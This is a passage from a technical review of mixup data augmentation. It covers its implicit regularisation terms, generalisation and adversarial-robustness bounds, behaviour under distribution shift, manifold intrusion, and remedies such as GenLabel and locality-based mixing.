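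Any benefit of mixup must therefore come from a non-linear network or a non-linear loss such as cross-entropy. Hanselle and colleagues also give small datasets on which mixup and ERM have different best solutions when the loss or the inputs are non-linear.

For such models, Carratino and colleagues approximate the loss near each shrunken example. Their main penalty measures the difference between the network's slope and the slope of a linear fit to the data, rescaled according to the network's confidence, whereas dropout penalises any slope. This fits the 2017 ablation, in which mixing the inputs and smoothing the labels separately gave only a small part of mixup's gain.

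### The three extra terms

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) derive a simpler formula in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* by rearranging the labels first. The loss against a soft label is the weighted average of the losses against the two original labels. Giving each blend a single label, $y_i$ with probability λ and $y_j$ with probability 1 − λ, produces the same loss on average.

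Suppose the draw gives $y_i$. This is more likely when λ is large, so among these cases λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, which leans towards 1. The cases with $y_j$ are the same after swapping the names of the two examples. Hence

$$R_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\,\alpha)}\ \mathbb{E}_{j}\ \ell\big(f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j),\ y_i\big)$$

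Mixup has the same average loss as training on blended inputs with one-hot labels, provided each example supplies the label in proportion to its share of the blend. A 70/30 blend, for example, gets the lighter example's label 30% of the time. The ablation in which mixing only the inputs barely helped was different, because each blend always took the heavier example's label.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Take two classes, with $y = 1$ for waterbird and $y = 0$ for landbird. Let $s(x)$ be the network's raw score for waterbird and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ the probability that follows from it. The cross-entropy is then $\ln(1+e^{s}) - ys$. Expanding it around $x_i$, for a small step of size 1 − λ towards $x_j$, and averaging over λ and $j$ gives

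$$R_{\text{mix}} \approx R_{\text{emp}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla s(x_i)\cdot(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\ \mathbb{E}_j\big[(\nabla s(x_i)\cdot(x_j - x_i))^2\big]$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\ \mathbb{E}_j\big[(x_j - x_i)^\top \nabla^2 s(x_i)\,(x_j - x_i)\big]$$

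The gradient $\nabla s$ is the list of slopes of the score, one for each pixel, and $\nabla^2 s$ contains its curvatures.

$R_1$ depends on the slope of the score from each example towards the average input, multiplied by $p - y$. For a waterbird with $p = 0.9$, $p - y$ is −0.1. If the score falls on the way to the average image, the slope is also negative, so the product is a positive penalty. The penalty is larger when the score falls more steeply or the error on the original example is larger.

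$R_2$ is the squared slope towards the other training examples, weighted by $p(1-p)$. It is never negative, so it always favours flatter scores. The weight is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty almost disappears for very confident predictions.

$R_3$ depends on the score's curvature. For a waterbird, it penalises a score that bends downwards on the way to other examples. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's score is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. $R_3$ is therefore zero in the formula, although the kinks still affect the real mixup loss.

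The mixing strength α enters only through two averages under the reweighted distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2] = \frac{\alpha}{2(2\alpha+1)}$$

| α | Average move towards the mean, $1-\bar{m}$ | $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$, weight of $R_1$ | $\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]$, weight of $R_2$ and $R_3$ before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
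| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Raising α from 0.2 to 1 multiplies all three terms by 2.3. Raising it further can add at most another 50%, because the weights level off at 0.5 and 0.25. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell sharply between α = 1 and α = 2, although the weights grow by only a fifth over that range. Effects that the formula leaves out therefore probably matter at large α.

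### How good the approximation is

Logistic regression, which feeds a linear score $s = w \cdot x$ into the cross-entropy, makes the terms easy to compute. The slope is $w$ everywhere and the curvature is zero. If the inputs have mean zero and the model classifies every training example correctly, then

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i |p_i - y_i|\,|w\cdot x_i|, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\big[(w\cdot x_i)^2 + w^\top\Sigma w\big]$$

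where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Both terms are positive.

With only two training examples, a waterbird at $x = 1$ and a landbird at $x = -1$, the ERM loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. This loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so the model becomes ever more certain. Under mixup with α = 1, the exact loss is lowest at $w \approx 3.5$, where the model gives each bird's correct class a probability of 97%.

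The approximation doesn't capture this. At $w = 3.5$ it gives a loss of 0.12, while the exact value is 0.27. It also has no minimum, since all its terms shrink to zero as the model grows more certain. A formula based on the slope at each bird doesn't describe the loss at a blend halfway between them, which is far from both. Carratino and colleagues' approximation does better in this case, with a minimum at $w \approx 4.0$, because its main term already includes the smoothed labels. Smoothed labels also keep the slope penalty from vanishing. A network trained towards 0.775 on the correct class has $p(1-p) = 0.17$ at that target, compared with 0.01 at 99% confidence.

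Both teams tested their formulas by training models with them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained logistic regression and a two-layer network on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, and the approximation's loss curves stayed close to those of real mixup. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with their approximate loss. The training and test curves matched mixup's, but they had to leave out the curvature term because it made training unstable. Neither test involved a large modern network.

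Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, extended the expansion to derivatives of every order and concluded that an accurate formula needs many of them. They also pointed out that $R_1$ can be negative. If the network misclassifies an example, the term can reward a steeper slope instead of penalising it. On CIFAR-10 they found negative coefficients early in training for two networks, but they plotted only the lowest coefficient over all examples and classes, so the plots don't show whether the total was negative.

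Their remedy adds the absolute value of an estimate of $R_1$ to the mixup loss. For a ReLU network without constant terms, on data with mean zero, the estimate can be computed from the raw scores and prediction errors alone, which takes one more pass through the network and no slopes. The change improved accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points over mixup. A stronger penalty of this type can apparently help, which is some evidence that the penalty is part of why mixup works.

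Experiments are consistent with this. In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between random pairs of training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its gradients were smaller.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) offers an explanation other than the penalty, based on which features a network learns from blended images. In *Mixup Regularization* (2025), El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues question averaging labels when a model must predict a whole probability distribution, such as a range of likely prices. They instead combine the probabilities that the model gives to the two original answers, and report better results than existing forms of mixup on synthetic and real data.

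### From a penalty to a bound on test error

A smoother model need not be more accurate on new data. To connect the two, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how far the expected loss on new examples can exceed the training loss. It covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. For logistic regression, the bound considers all weights that satisfy

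$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\cdot w^\top \Sigma w \le \gamma$$

The left side is the squared-slope penalty in slightly different form, and γ is the limit on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such model has

$$L(w) \le R_{\text{emp}}(w) + C\,\max\Big\{\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\Big)^{1/4}, \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}\sqrt{\frac{\text{rank}(\Sigma)}{n}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

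$L(w)$ is the expected loss on new examples, and $C$ and $B$ are constants. The middle term grows with the flexibility of the allowed models, and the last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training set. A smaller γ lowers the middle term, and quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

The rank of Σ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. A penalty that treats all weights alike would have the number of input features in its place. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. If the images varied in only 100 independent directions, using the rank instead would make the middle term 5.5 times smaller. In real photographs, camera noise gives almost every direction some variance, so the rank is usually close to the number of features and this advantage mostly disappears.

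The theorem assumes that inputs, labels and weights are bounded, and that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It also needs a constant ρ above zero with

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\big)^2 \ge \rho\,\min\{1,\ \mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^2]\}$$

This keeps the model from becoming so certain that $p(1-p)$ vanishes, as it does in the approximation for the two birds. Bounded weights are enough to prevent that.

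The argument that mixup leads to a small γ is weaker than the bound itself. Zhang, Deng and colleagues divide every blend by its own λ, arguing that rescaling the inputs doesn't affect a linear model. But the model's weights can only absorb a factor common to all blends, not a different one for each. The resulting penalty has weight $\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2]$, which is infinite for every α up to 1, the range that most image training uses. Above 1 it equals (α + 1)/(α − 1), which falls as α rises, whereas the weights in the three-term formula rise. For logistic regression one can avoid the problem, because $R_2$ already contains the penalised quantity with a finite weight.

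Their extension to neural networks is harder to defend. They derive a penalty on the output weights of a two-layer network trained with squared error and mixup on its hidden-layer features. But the output is linear in those features, so Hanselle and colleagues' exact formula applies, and it contains no such penalty. For this network, mixup at the hidden layer has the same best solutions as ERM.

Kimura (2020), in *Why Mixup Improves the Model Performance*, uses a related measure of flexibility to argue that mixup helps most when the training set is small and varied. Kimura subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't prove a benefit because two bounds can differ even when the quantities they bound are equal.

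Kimura's measurements also conflict with those in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, he found the gap between training and test loss grew from 0.006 at α = 0.1 to 0.130 at α = 4, while Zhang and colleagues found that the gap shrank as α grew. Zhang and colleagues measured training error on real images. If Kimura measured training loss on blended images, that could explain the difference, because blends have soft labels and their loss cannot reach zero.

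### Small attacks and strong attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small deliberate change that makes a classifier fail, often one that people cannot see. Steep predictions make such changes easier to find, so a penalty on slopes ought to help. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. For an attack that may move an input by a distance of at most η, the highest loss is approximately

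$$\ell + \eta\,|p-y|\,\lVert w\rVert + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. These terms have the same form as $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the model classifies every training example correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as high as the average loss under an attack of size

$$\eta_i = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\cdot\frac{|w\cdot x_i|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

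on each example. Minimising the mixup loss therefore also keeps the loss under these attacks low.

The fraction in this formula is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The theorem thus covers attacks that move the example one seventh of the way to the boundary at α = 0.2, one third at α = 1, and never more than half. An attack of that size cannot change a linear classifier's answer, only its confidence. The proof extends to ReLU networks without constant terms, with the distance calculated from the slope at each example.

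The theorem gives one attack size for all examples, so it has to use the least favourable one. In a test with 100 random points, the angle factor that sets this size was 0.00002 before training and 0.06 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several points had factors above 0.8, so the shared guarantee is much weaker than the guarantee for a typical point.

The original paper tested ResNet-101 networks for ImageNet against two attacks. The one-step attack calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount, 4 units, in the direction that increases the loss. The iterated attack takes ten smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the direction each time. The attacker makes the images using the network under attack in the white-box case, and a separate network trained with ERM in the black-box case. The table gives errors in per cent.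 A top-5 error means that the correct class was not among the network's five most likely answers.

| Attack | ERM, top-1 | Mixup, top-1 | ERM, top-5 | Mixup, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| White-box, iterated | 99.9 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| Black-box, iterated | 57.3 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Mixup lowered the error under the one-step white-box attack from 90.7% to 75.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 2.7 times more robust, which is the ratio of the accuracies (24.8% to 9.3%). Under the iterated attack, the mixup network still failed on 99.6% of the images, and its top-5 error was higher than ERM's. Both attacks were allowed the same amount of change to each image, so almost every image had a misclassified version within that limit, and mixup only made it harder to find in a single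 step. This is consistent with a theorem that limits the rise in loss close to each example but doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to the boundary.

The black-box results are better for mixup, but they measure how well an attack on one network carries over to another. An attacker who can query or copy the mixup network can do more damage than the attacks in these tests.

### What the penalty does when the data shift

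All three terms measure slope or curvature only along the differences between training inputs, so the slope and curvature in directions where those inputs don't differ have no effect on the penalty. Suppose a new hospital's scanner gives tissue images a tint that no training image has. Blends of the training images don't have the tint either, so mixup places no limit on how strongly the network reacts to it. The same holds for any input far outside the training data, because blends always lie between training examples.

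The account predicts some benefit for shifts that keep the test inputs near the training data, and there is evidence for it. Hanselle and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog. When they chose the settings on undistorted images, the error was 25.1% with ERM and 23.0% with mixup. Mixup also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.159 to 0.107.

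A method that trains directly on inputs with small harmful changes reached a lower error of 19.5%. It explicitly reduces sensitivity to small changes, whereas mixup does so as a side effect.

Spurious correlations are a different problem, because the misleading feature varies a lot within the training data. The penalty applies to that feature, but also to the useful ones. Carratino and colleagues' version draws the network towards a linear fit, which uses whatever predicts the training labels. Suppose a model can read a bird's shape correctly 90% of the time, and the background matches the bird's class 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds. If the two classes are equally common and the errors are independent, least squares gives the background a weight of 0.67 and the shape a weight of 0.32, and smoothing the predictions doesn't correct this.

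*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) reaches a similar result for mixing examples from different environments, meaning different sources of data. In its simplified model, a prediction is the input multiplied by two trained weights, and the loss is the squared error. Mixing keeps the form of the loss and changes only averages of the data, mainly the average product of input and label and the average squared input. If the environments differ, these changes can shift the best weights, but mixing adds no separate term to the loss that favours features which work in every environment.

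Carratino and colleagues tested one consequence of their theory on shifted data. Since mixup trains a network on shrunken inputs and labels, they argue that one should shrink each test input in the same way and then undo the shrinking in the output:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \bar{y}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\Big) + \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\,f\big(\bar{m}x + (1-\bar{m})\bar{x}\big)$$

Here $f$ returns raw scores. At α = 0.5, $\bar{m}$ is 0.82, so the correction multiplies the scores by 1.22, which by itself makes the predictions more confident. The table shows results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5, averaged over ten runs.

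| Test photographs | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7 | 77.8 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNetV2, a new test set of the same kind | 65.8 | 65.9 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet-C, with artificial distortions | 47.6 | 47.2 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because networks fail on them | 2.3 | 2.3 | 31.6 | 43.2 |

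On ordinary test images, the correction cut the calibration error by more than half. On all three shifted sets, it worsened calibration and hardly changed accuracy. On distorted CIFAR images, the correction's disadvantage grew as the distortion got stronger. These results are consistent with Carratino and colleagues' statement that their analysis holds only for test data from the training distribution. A network is less accurate on unfamiliar photographs, so a correction that raises its confidence to suit familiar ones makes it overconfident.

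## When the mixed label is wrong for the mixed input

Mixup gives a 70/30 blend of two examples a 70/30 label, whatever the blend looks like. That label usually doesn't conflict with any real data, because the blend doesn't look like a real photograph. But mixup trains the network on a wrong label when the line between the two examples passes through a third example of another class, or through inputs whose true class probabilities don't change at a steady rate along the line.

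### Blends that land on real data

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, gave the name manifold intrusion to cases where a mixed input is also a valid input with a different correct label. The data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as every image of a handwritten digit, and they assume that each valid input has exactly one correct label. An even blend of a "1" and a "5" can look like an "8", but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". If the training set contains the same image labelled "8", no function can fit both labels, so the network fits the real examples less well.

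Their proof also covers a milder conflict. A blend that is 95% gull may still be a valid photograph of a gull, so its correct label is (1, 0) rather than (0.95, 0.05). *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for blends that land in a class neither example belongs to.

Three training examples are enough to produce a blend with the wrong label. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with −1 and 1 in class A and 0 in class B. Mixup labels every blend of −1 and 1 as A, because both are in class A, but blending them equally gives 0, which is in class B.

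Sohn and colleagues work out what this does to a classifier with one adjustable threshold θ. The classifier gives class A a probability of |x|/(2θ) up to |x| = 2θ and 100% beyond that, so its prediction switches from B to A at |x| = θ. A threshold of 1/2 puts the boundary halfway between the classes. With α = 1 and squared error, they find that a threshold of 7/16 minimises the mixup loss. When they drop the outer pair, the best threshold returns to 1/2.

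Their calculation has a slip. It counts the error on both classes for the two pairs that include 0, but on only one class for the outer pair. Counting both classes throughout, the total loss over the three pairs is

$$\frac{4}{3}\Big[(1-2\theta)^2 + \theta\Big]$$

The squared term comes from the pairs that include 0 and is lowest at θ = 1/2. The lone θ comes from the outer pair and falls as the class-B region shrinks. The sum is lowest at θ = 3/8, so the outer pair does more harm than Sohn and colleagues report. All three training examples stay on the correct side of the boundary, but a new input at 0.45 is now classified as A, even though it is closer to the class-B example than to either of the others.

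This problem can be large in data with few features. Blends of points on a ring can fall inside the ring, where another class may lie. On one synthetic dataset made of circles, Sohn and colleagues found mixup 34 percentage points less accurate than ERM. On five small real datasets, it was 7.6 to 12.4 points worse. They chose these datasets to illustrate failures, so the figures don't measure how often mixup fails.

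Sohn and colleagues ran a broader test on 38 real datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features. They counted a blend as intruding if its nearest real example belonged to neither class of the pair, and they trained with and without such blends. Removing them raised accuracy by more than one point on 24 datasets and changed it by less than one point on the other 14.

### Wrong labels without a collision

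The same three inputs show that intrusion is only part of the problem. Hanselle and colleagues give them the targets 1, 0 and 1 and fit the curve $b + wx^2$ with squared error. ERM fits all three exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Hanselle and colleagues prove that this curve does not minimise the mixup loss at α = 1.

Mixup's best-fitting curve predicts 0.35 at 0, where the target is 0, and 1.06 at the outer inputs. Without blends of the outer pair, the prediction at 0 improves to 0.14. The remaining error comes from pairs such as 0 and 1, whose even blend has a label of 0.5 at input 0.5, where the curve through the data has a value of 0.25. No training example lies at 0.5 to conflict with that label, but the label still pulls the fitted curve away from the data.

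Their other example is a classification problem with four data points at input −1 and four at input 1. One of the four at −1 is positive and three of the four at 1 are positive, so the positive rates are 1/4 and 3/4. Logistic regression trained by ERM matches both rates exactly, with a slope of ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and no intercept.

Pairs that share an input keep it when blended, and their average label is still the positive rate there. Pairs with opposite inputs land at a point $u$ that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and their average label is

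$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{u}{4}$$

Everywhere between the two inputs, the logistic ERM curve is further from 50% than this line. At $u = 0.5$, the curve is at 63.4% and the line at 62.5%. Mixup therefore pushes the model towards a flatter curve that no longer matches the data.

In this example, mixup's best slope is about 1.087, which lowers the predicted positive rate at 1 only slightly, from 75.0% to 74.8%. The shift is much larger when the labels are certain, as in the earlier example with one waterbird and one landbird.

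Sohn and colleagues make a similar point about well-separated classes. Suppose the inputs of two classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. A blend at position λ then truly belongs to the class centred on 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda-1/2)/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 0.25, a blend that is 70% one class has a 96% chance of belonging to that class, but mixup gives the class a weight of only 70%. The team compared mixup's straight-line labels with S-shaped labels of this kind in logistic regression on 160 small datasets, after removing intruding blends. The S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy on 87 datasets, lower accuracy on 50 and the same on 23. So mixup's labels are often too soft, but the correct curve differs between datasets.

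### The best possible classifier under mixup

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, derive what a very flexible network would learn if it minimised the mixup loss completely. Their formula adds up the contributions of every pair of classes, and it simplifies to an average:

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\tilde{y}\ \big|\ \tilde{x} \text{ lies within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\,\big]$$

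At each point $x$, the best possible classifier predicts the average soft label of all blends within distance ε of $x$, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

On a finite training set, this limit classifies every training example correctly, even when there is intrusion, because mixup sometimes pairs an example with itself. This puts a fixed share of the training data exactly at that example's point, while blends of other pairs spread out along their lines and have zero probability of landing exactly there. But the ideal function may have to jump to the correct label at that single point and back again. A network's output is continuous and can change only at a limited rate, so it behaves more like $h_\epsilon$ with ε above zero.

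Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a model trained with mixup can then misclassify its own training data. Their dataset has inputs 0, 1 and 2 in classes A, B and A, which is the three-point example shifted by one. With a large α, nearly all blends of 0 and 2 land close to 1. Random pairing draws 0 with 2 in two out of nine cases and 1 with itself in one out of nine, so the average label near 1 approaches 2/3 for class A, even though 1 belongs to class B. For every ε, some α is large enough to cause this error.

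They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on these three points. The table gives the probability that the trained network assigned to class A for each point.

| α | At 0 (class A) | At 1 (class B) | At 2 (class A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 15.6% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 65.0% | 99.7% |

At α = 1 the network classified all three points correctly. At α = 32 and α = 128 it misclassified the middle one, and its output moved towards the predicted two thirds. The team also built datasets of the same kind on which mixup fails at α = 1.

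Mixup succeeds if no training example lies on a line between two others when at least one of those two belongs to a different class from it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the best mixup classifier is then correct and continuous at every training example, so a network's output doesn't need to change abruptly at those points.

Large image datasets seem to come close to meeting this condition. The team trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs, with α as high as 1,024. At α = 1,024 almost every blend is an even mixture, but accuracy on the original training images stayed within one point of ERM's. The team also measured how close blends came to real training images of a class outside the pair. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. They consider these distances large enough for a network to fit both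 the blends and the real images.

Guo and colleagues had blamed intrusion for the poor results of large α on a fifth of CIFAR-100. These measurements count against that explanation but don't settle the matter. Chidambaram and colleagues also used only a fifth of each dataset, and a fuller set would have images closer to the blends. Distance in pixels is a poor guide to what an image shows, since a blend can look like an "8" without being near any particular "8". Finally, a network can fit its training images and still make more mistakes on new ones.

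Distances inside a trained network support the same conclusion as the pixel distances. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measures how far blends lie from examples of other classes in the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The average distance was 0.46 for mixup, 0.47 for hidden-layer mixup and between 0.45 and 0.47 for three newer methods. Real examples occupy so little of the feature space that most blends land in empty regions, so intrusion is unlikely to explain why one mixing method beats another in this setting. El-Laham and colleagues warn that hidden-layer mixup can still suffer from intrusion, because the learned features are not guaranteed to arrange the classes in a way that prevents it.

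Chidambaram and colleagues' formula also covers cases in which mixup helps. It assigns a new input to class A if the input is nearer to the class-A end of every blending line through it and no line between other classes passes through that point. The boundary can therefore follow the shape of the data. On two interlocking crescents of points, a network trained by ERM separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position, while networks trained with mixup learned a strongly curved boundary.

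Linear classifiers often gain nothing from mixup. For random Gaussian inputs with many more features than examples, mixup and ERM provably almost always give the same classifier, up to the scale of its weights. With 100 examples, the proof needs about 4,700 features.

### Long training and the wrong labels

Wrong labels may do little harm to a network that fits the blends only roughly. To test what happens as the fit improves, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, without crops or flips. After about 200 epochs, the mixup network's test accuracy kept falling even though its training loss was still going down. The ERM network's accuracy showed no such decline.

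The pattern recurred on 30% of CIFAR-10 and with a larger network on CIFAR-100. It also appeared when the team added crops and flips, cut both training sets to 10% and trained for up to 7,000 epochs, although on CIFAR-10 the turning point came much later than without these changes.

Soft labels keep mixup's training loss above zero. For $C$ equally common classes and α = 1, Liu and colleagues show that the lowest possible loss is

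$$\frac{C-1}{2C}$$

which is 0.45 for ten classes. How close a network gets to this value indicates how completely it has fitted the blends, including those with wrong labels.

They explain the late decline by treating the errors in mixed labels as noise. Suppose one draws a class at random from the mixed soft label, and another from the true class probabilities at the blended input. The two draws disagree with a probability of at least

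$$\frac{1}{2}\max_k\Big|f_k(\tilde{x}) - \big[\lambda f_k(x_i) + (1-\lambda)f_k(x_j)\big]\Big|$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ at input $x$. The bound is zero only if the class probabilities change in a straight line between the two examples. Liu and colleagues state it for the most likely class under each distribution, but in that form it fails. If a 70/30 blend truly belongs to the heavier class, the most likely class is correct, although the bound is above zero.

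The next step uses a simpler model, a weighted sum of fixed features trained by gradient descent on squared error. Along any one direction in which the weights can move, the weight after training time $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \theta^* + (\theta_0-\theta^*)\,e^{-kt} + \theta^{\text{noise}}\,(1-e^{-kt})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weight, $\theta^*$ is the weight that correct labels would give, $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ is the shift due to errors in the mixed labels, and $k$ is the speed of learning in that direction. Early in training, the weight mostly moves towards $\theta^*$. Later, the noise term dominates.

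For example, suppose a weight starts at 0, its correct value is 1 and the noise shift is 0.3. The weight rises past 1 and settles at 1.3, so stopping as it passes 1 gives the best result. With a noise shift of −0.3, the weight settles at 0.7 and longer training always helps. Under the formula, test error can therefore fall and then rise, but it doesn't have to in every direction.

The derivation assumes more blends than weights, so the model can't learn a separate answer for each blend. CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs form 2.5 billion ordered pairs for a single value of λ, while a ResNet-50 has fewer than 30 million weights. The larger difference between the derivation and practice is that real networks also change their features and usually train with cross-entropy.

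These results are consistent with the benefit of longer training that Bassam and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Those networks trained for at most 320 epochs on far more photographs, which the team also altered at random. More data and more alterations both seem to delay the decline, so ordinary ImageNet recipes probably stop before it starts. Someone who trains on a few thousand images for thousands of epochs should watch the test error.

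### Remedies and their gains

Guo and colleagues proposed learning which mixing coefficients are safe. Their method, AdaMixUp, trains two helper networks alongside the classifier. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), one proposes how to mix the examples and the other predicts whether the result would intrude on real data. The joint loss has separate terms for real examples, blends and intrusion. AdaMixUp can also blend more than two examples at a time. Guo and colleagues report that it beats mixup by a large margin on several image tasks.

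GenLabel, the method of Sohn and colleagues, keeps every blend and corrects its label. It first estimates the density $p_c(x)$ of each class $c$, which measures how common inputs like $x$ are in that class. The new label gives each class a weight of

$$\frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{c'} p_{c'}(\tilde{x})}$$

When a blend lands among the examples of a third class, its label gives nearly all the weight to that class. The density estimates are imperfect, so training uses a weighted average of this label and mixup's label, with the weighting chosen by cross-validation.

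Sohn and colleagues tested GenLabel with logistic regression on 109 small datasets at α = 1. The table gives the share of datasets on which GenLabel's accuracy was more than half a point higher or lower than each alternative's.

| Alternative | GenLabel higher | Within half a point | GenLabel lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 59.6% | 17.4% | 23.0% |
| Mixup without intruding blends | 56.9% | 16.5% | 26.6% |
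| AdaMixUp | 46.8% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| Density estimates alone, as a classifier | 44.0% | 23.9% | 32.1% |
| ERM | 37.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

GenLabel clearly improves on mixup here, but it beats ERM only slightly more often than it loses. On data like these, correcting the labels mostly undoes harm from mixup that ordinary training would have avoided. The selection of datasets also favours GenLabel, because the team kept only the 109 of 160 on which the density estimates alone classified more than 95% of the training examples correctly.

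On images, GenLabel's gains over mixup are small. The image version estimates the densities from the network's hidden features during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.34 | 94.57 | 74.48 | 58.13 |
| AdaMixUp | 99.32 | 95.45 | – | – |
| Mixup | 99.27 | 95.68 | 77.65 | 59.46 |
| Mixup with GenLabel | 99.36 | 96.09 | 78.04 | 59.78 |

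Correcting the labels added 0.1 to 0.4 points. In this comparison AdaMixUp did slightly worse than plain mixup on CIFAR-10, and it needs about three times the computation of GenLabel. The results fit the distance measurements, since blends of photographs rarely come close enough to other photographs for a corrected label to matter much.

For text, *inversedMixup* (2026) also replaces the mixed labels. It turns each blend back into a sentence, then uses a language model to choose a single class for that sentence.

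Mixing only near neighbours attacks both kinds of wrong label. Liu and colleagues show why for regression. If the true function curves upwards with a curvature of at least ρ, the mixed label is too high by at least

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

Halving the distance between the two examples cuts this minimum error to a quarter. A shorter line between them is also less likely to pass through another class.

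Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, weight the loss of each blend by how close its two examples are. In the simplest version, a blend counts only if one example is among the other's $K$ nearest neighbours in the batch. With $K = 0$ the method is ERM, and with $K$ as large as the dataset it is mixup. For inputs evenly spaced around a ring, they prove that as $K$ grows, the best function flattens towards the average label and fits the training labels less well.

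Baena and colleagues report better accuracy than mixup on standard image benchmarks. But in an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, pairing near neighbours lost most of mixup's gain on CIFAR-10. Distant pairs apparently contribute much of mixup's benefit on images, so a small $K$ can reduce accuracy more than the wrong labels do. Users therefore have to tune $K$ for each dataset.

Mixup can also spread labels that were wrong before any mixing. *SelectMix* (2025) cites a CIFAR-10 result with 40% random training labels, where mixup's test accuracy was 12 points below ERM's. Zhang and colleagues had found a large advantage for mixup with random labels, but they used strong mixing (α = 32), which may explain part of the disagreement. *SelectMix* proposes finding examples whose label disagrees with a confident prediction and mixing each one with examples of the class it probably belongs to. The soft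 label then gives some weight to the likely correct class, which random pairing would often leave out.

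## Which features mixup leads a network to learn

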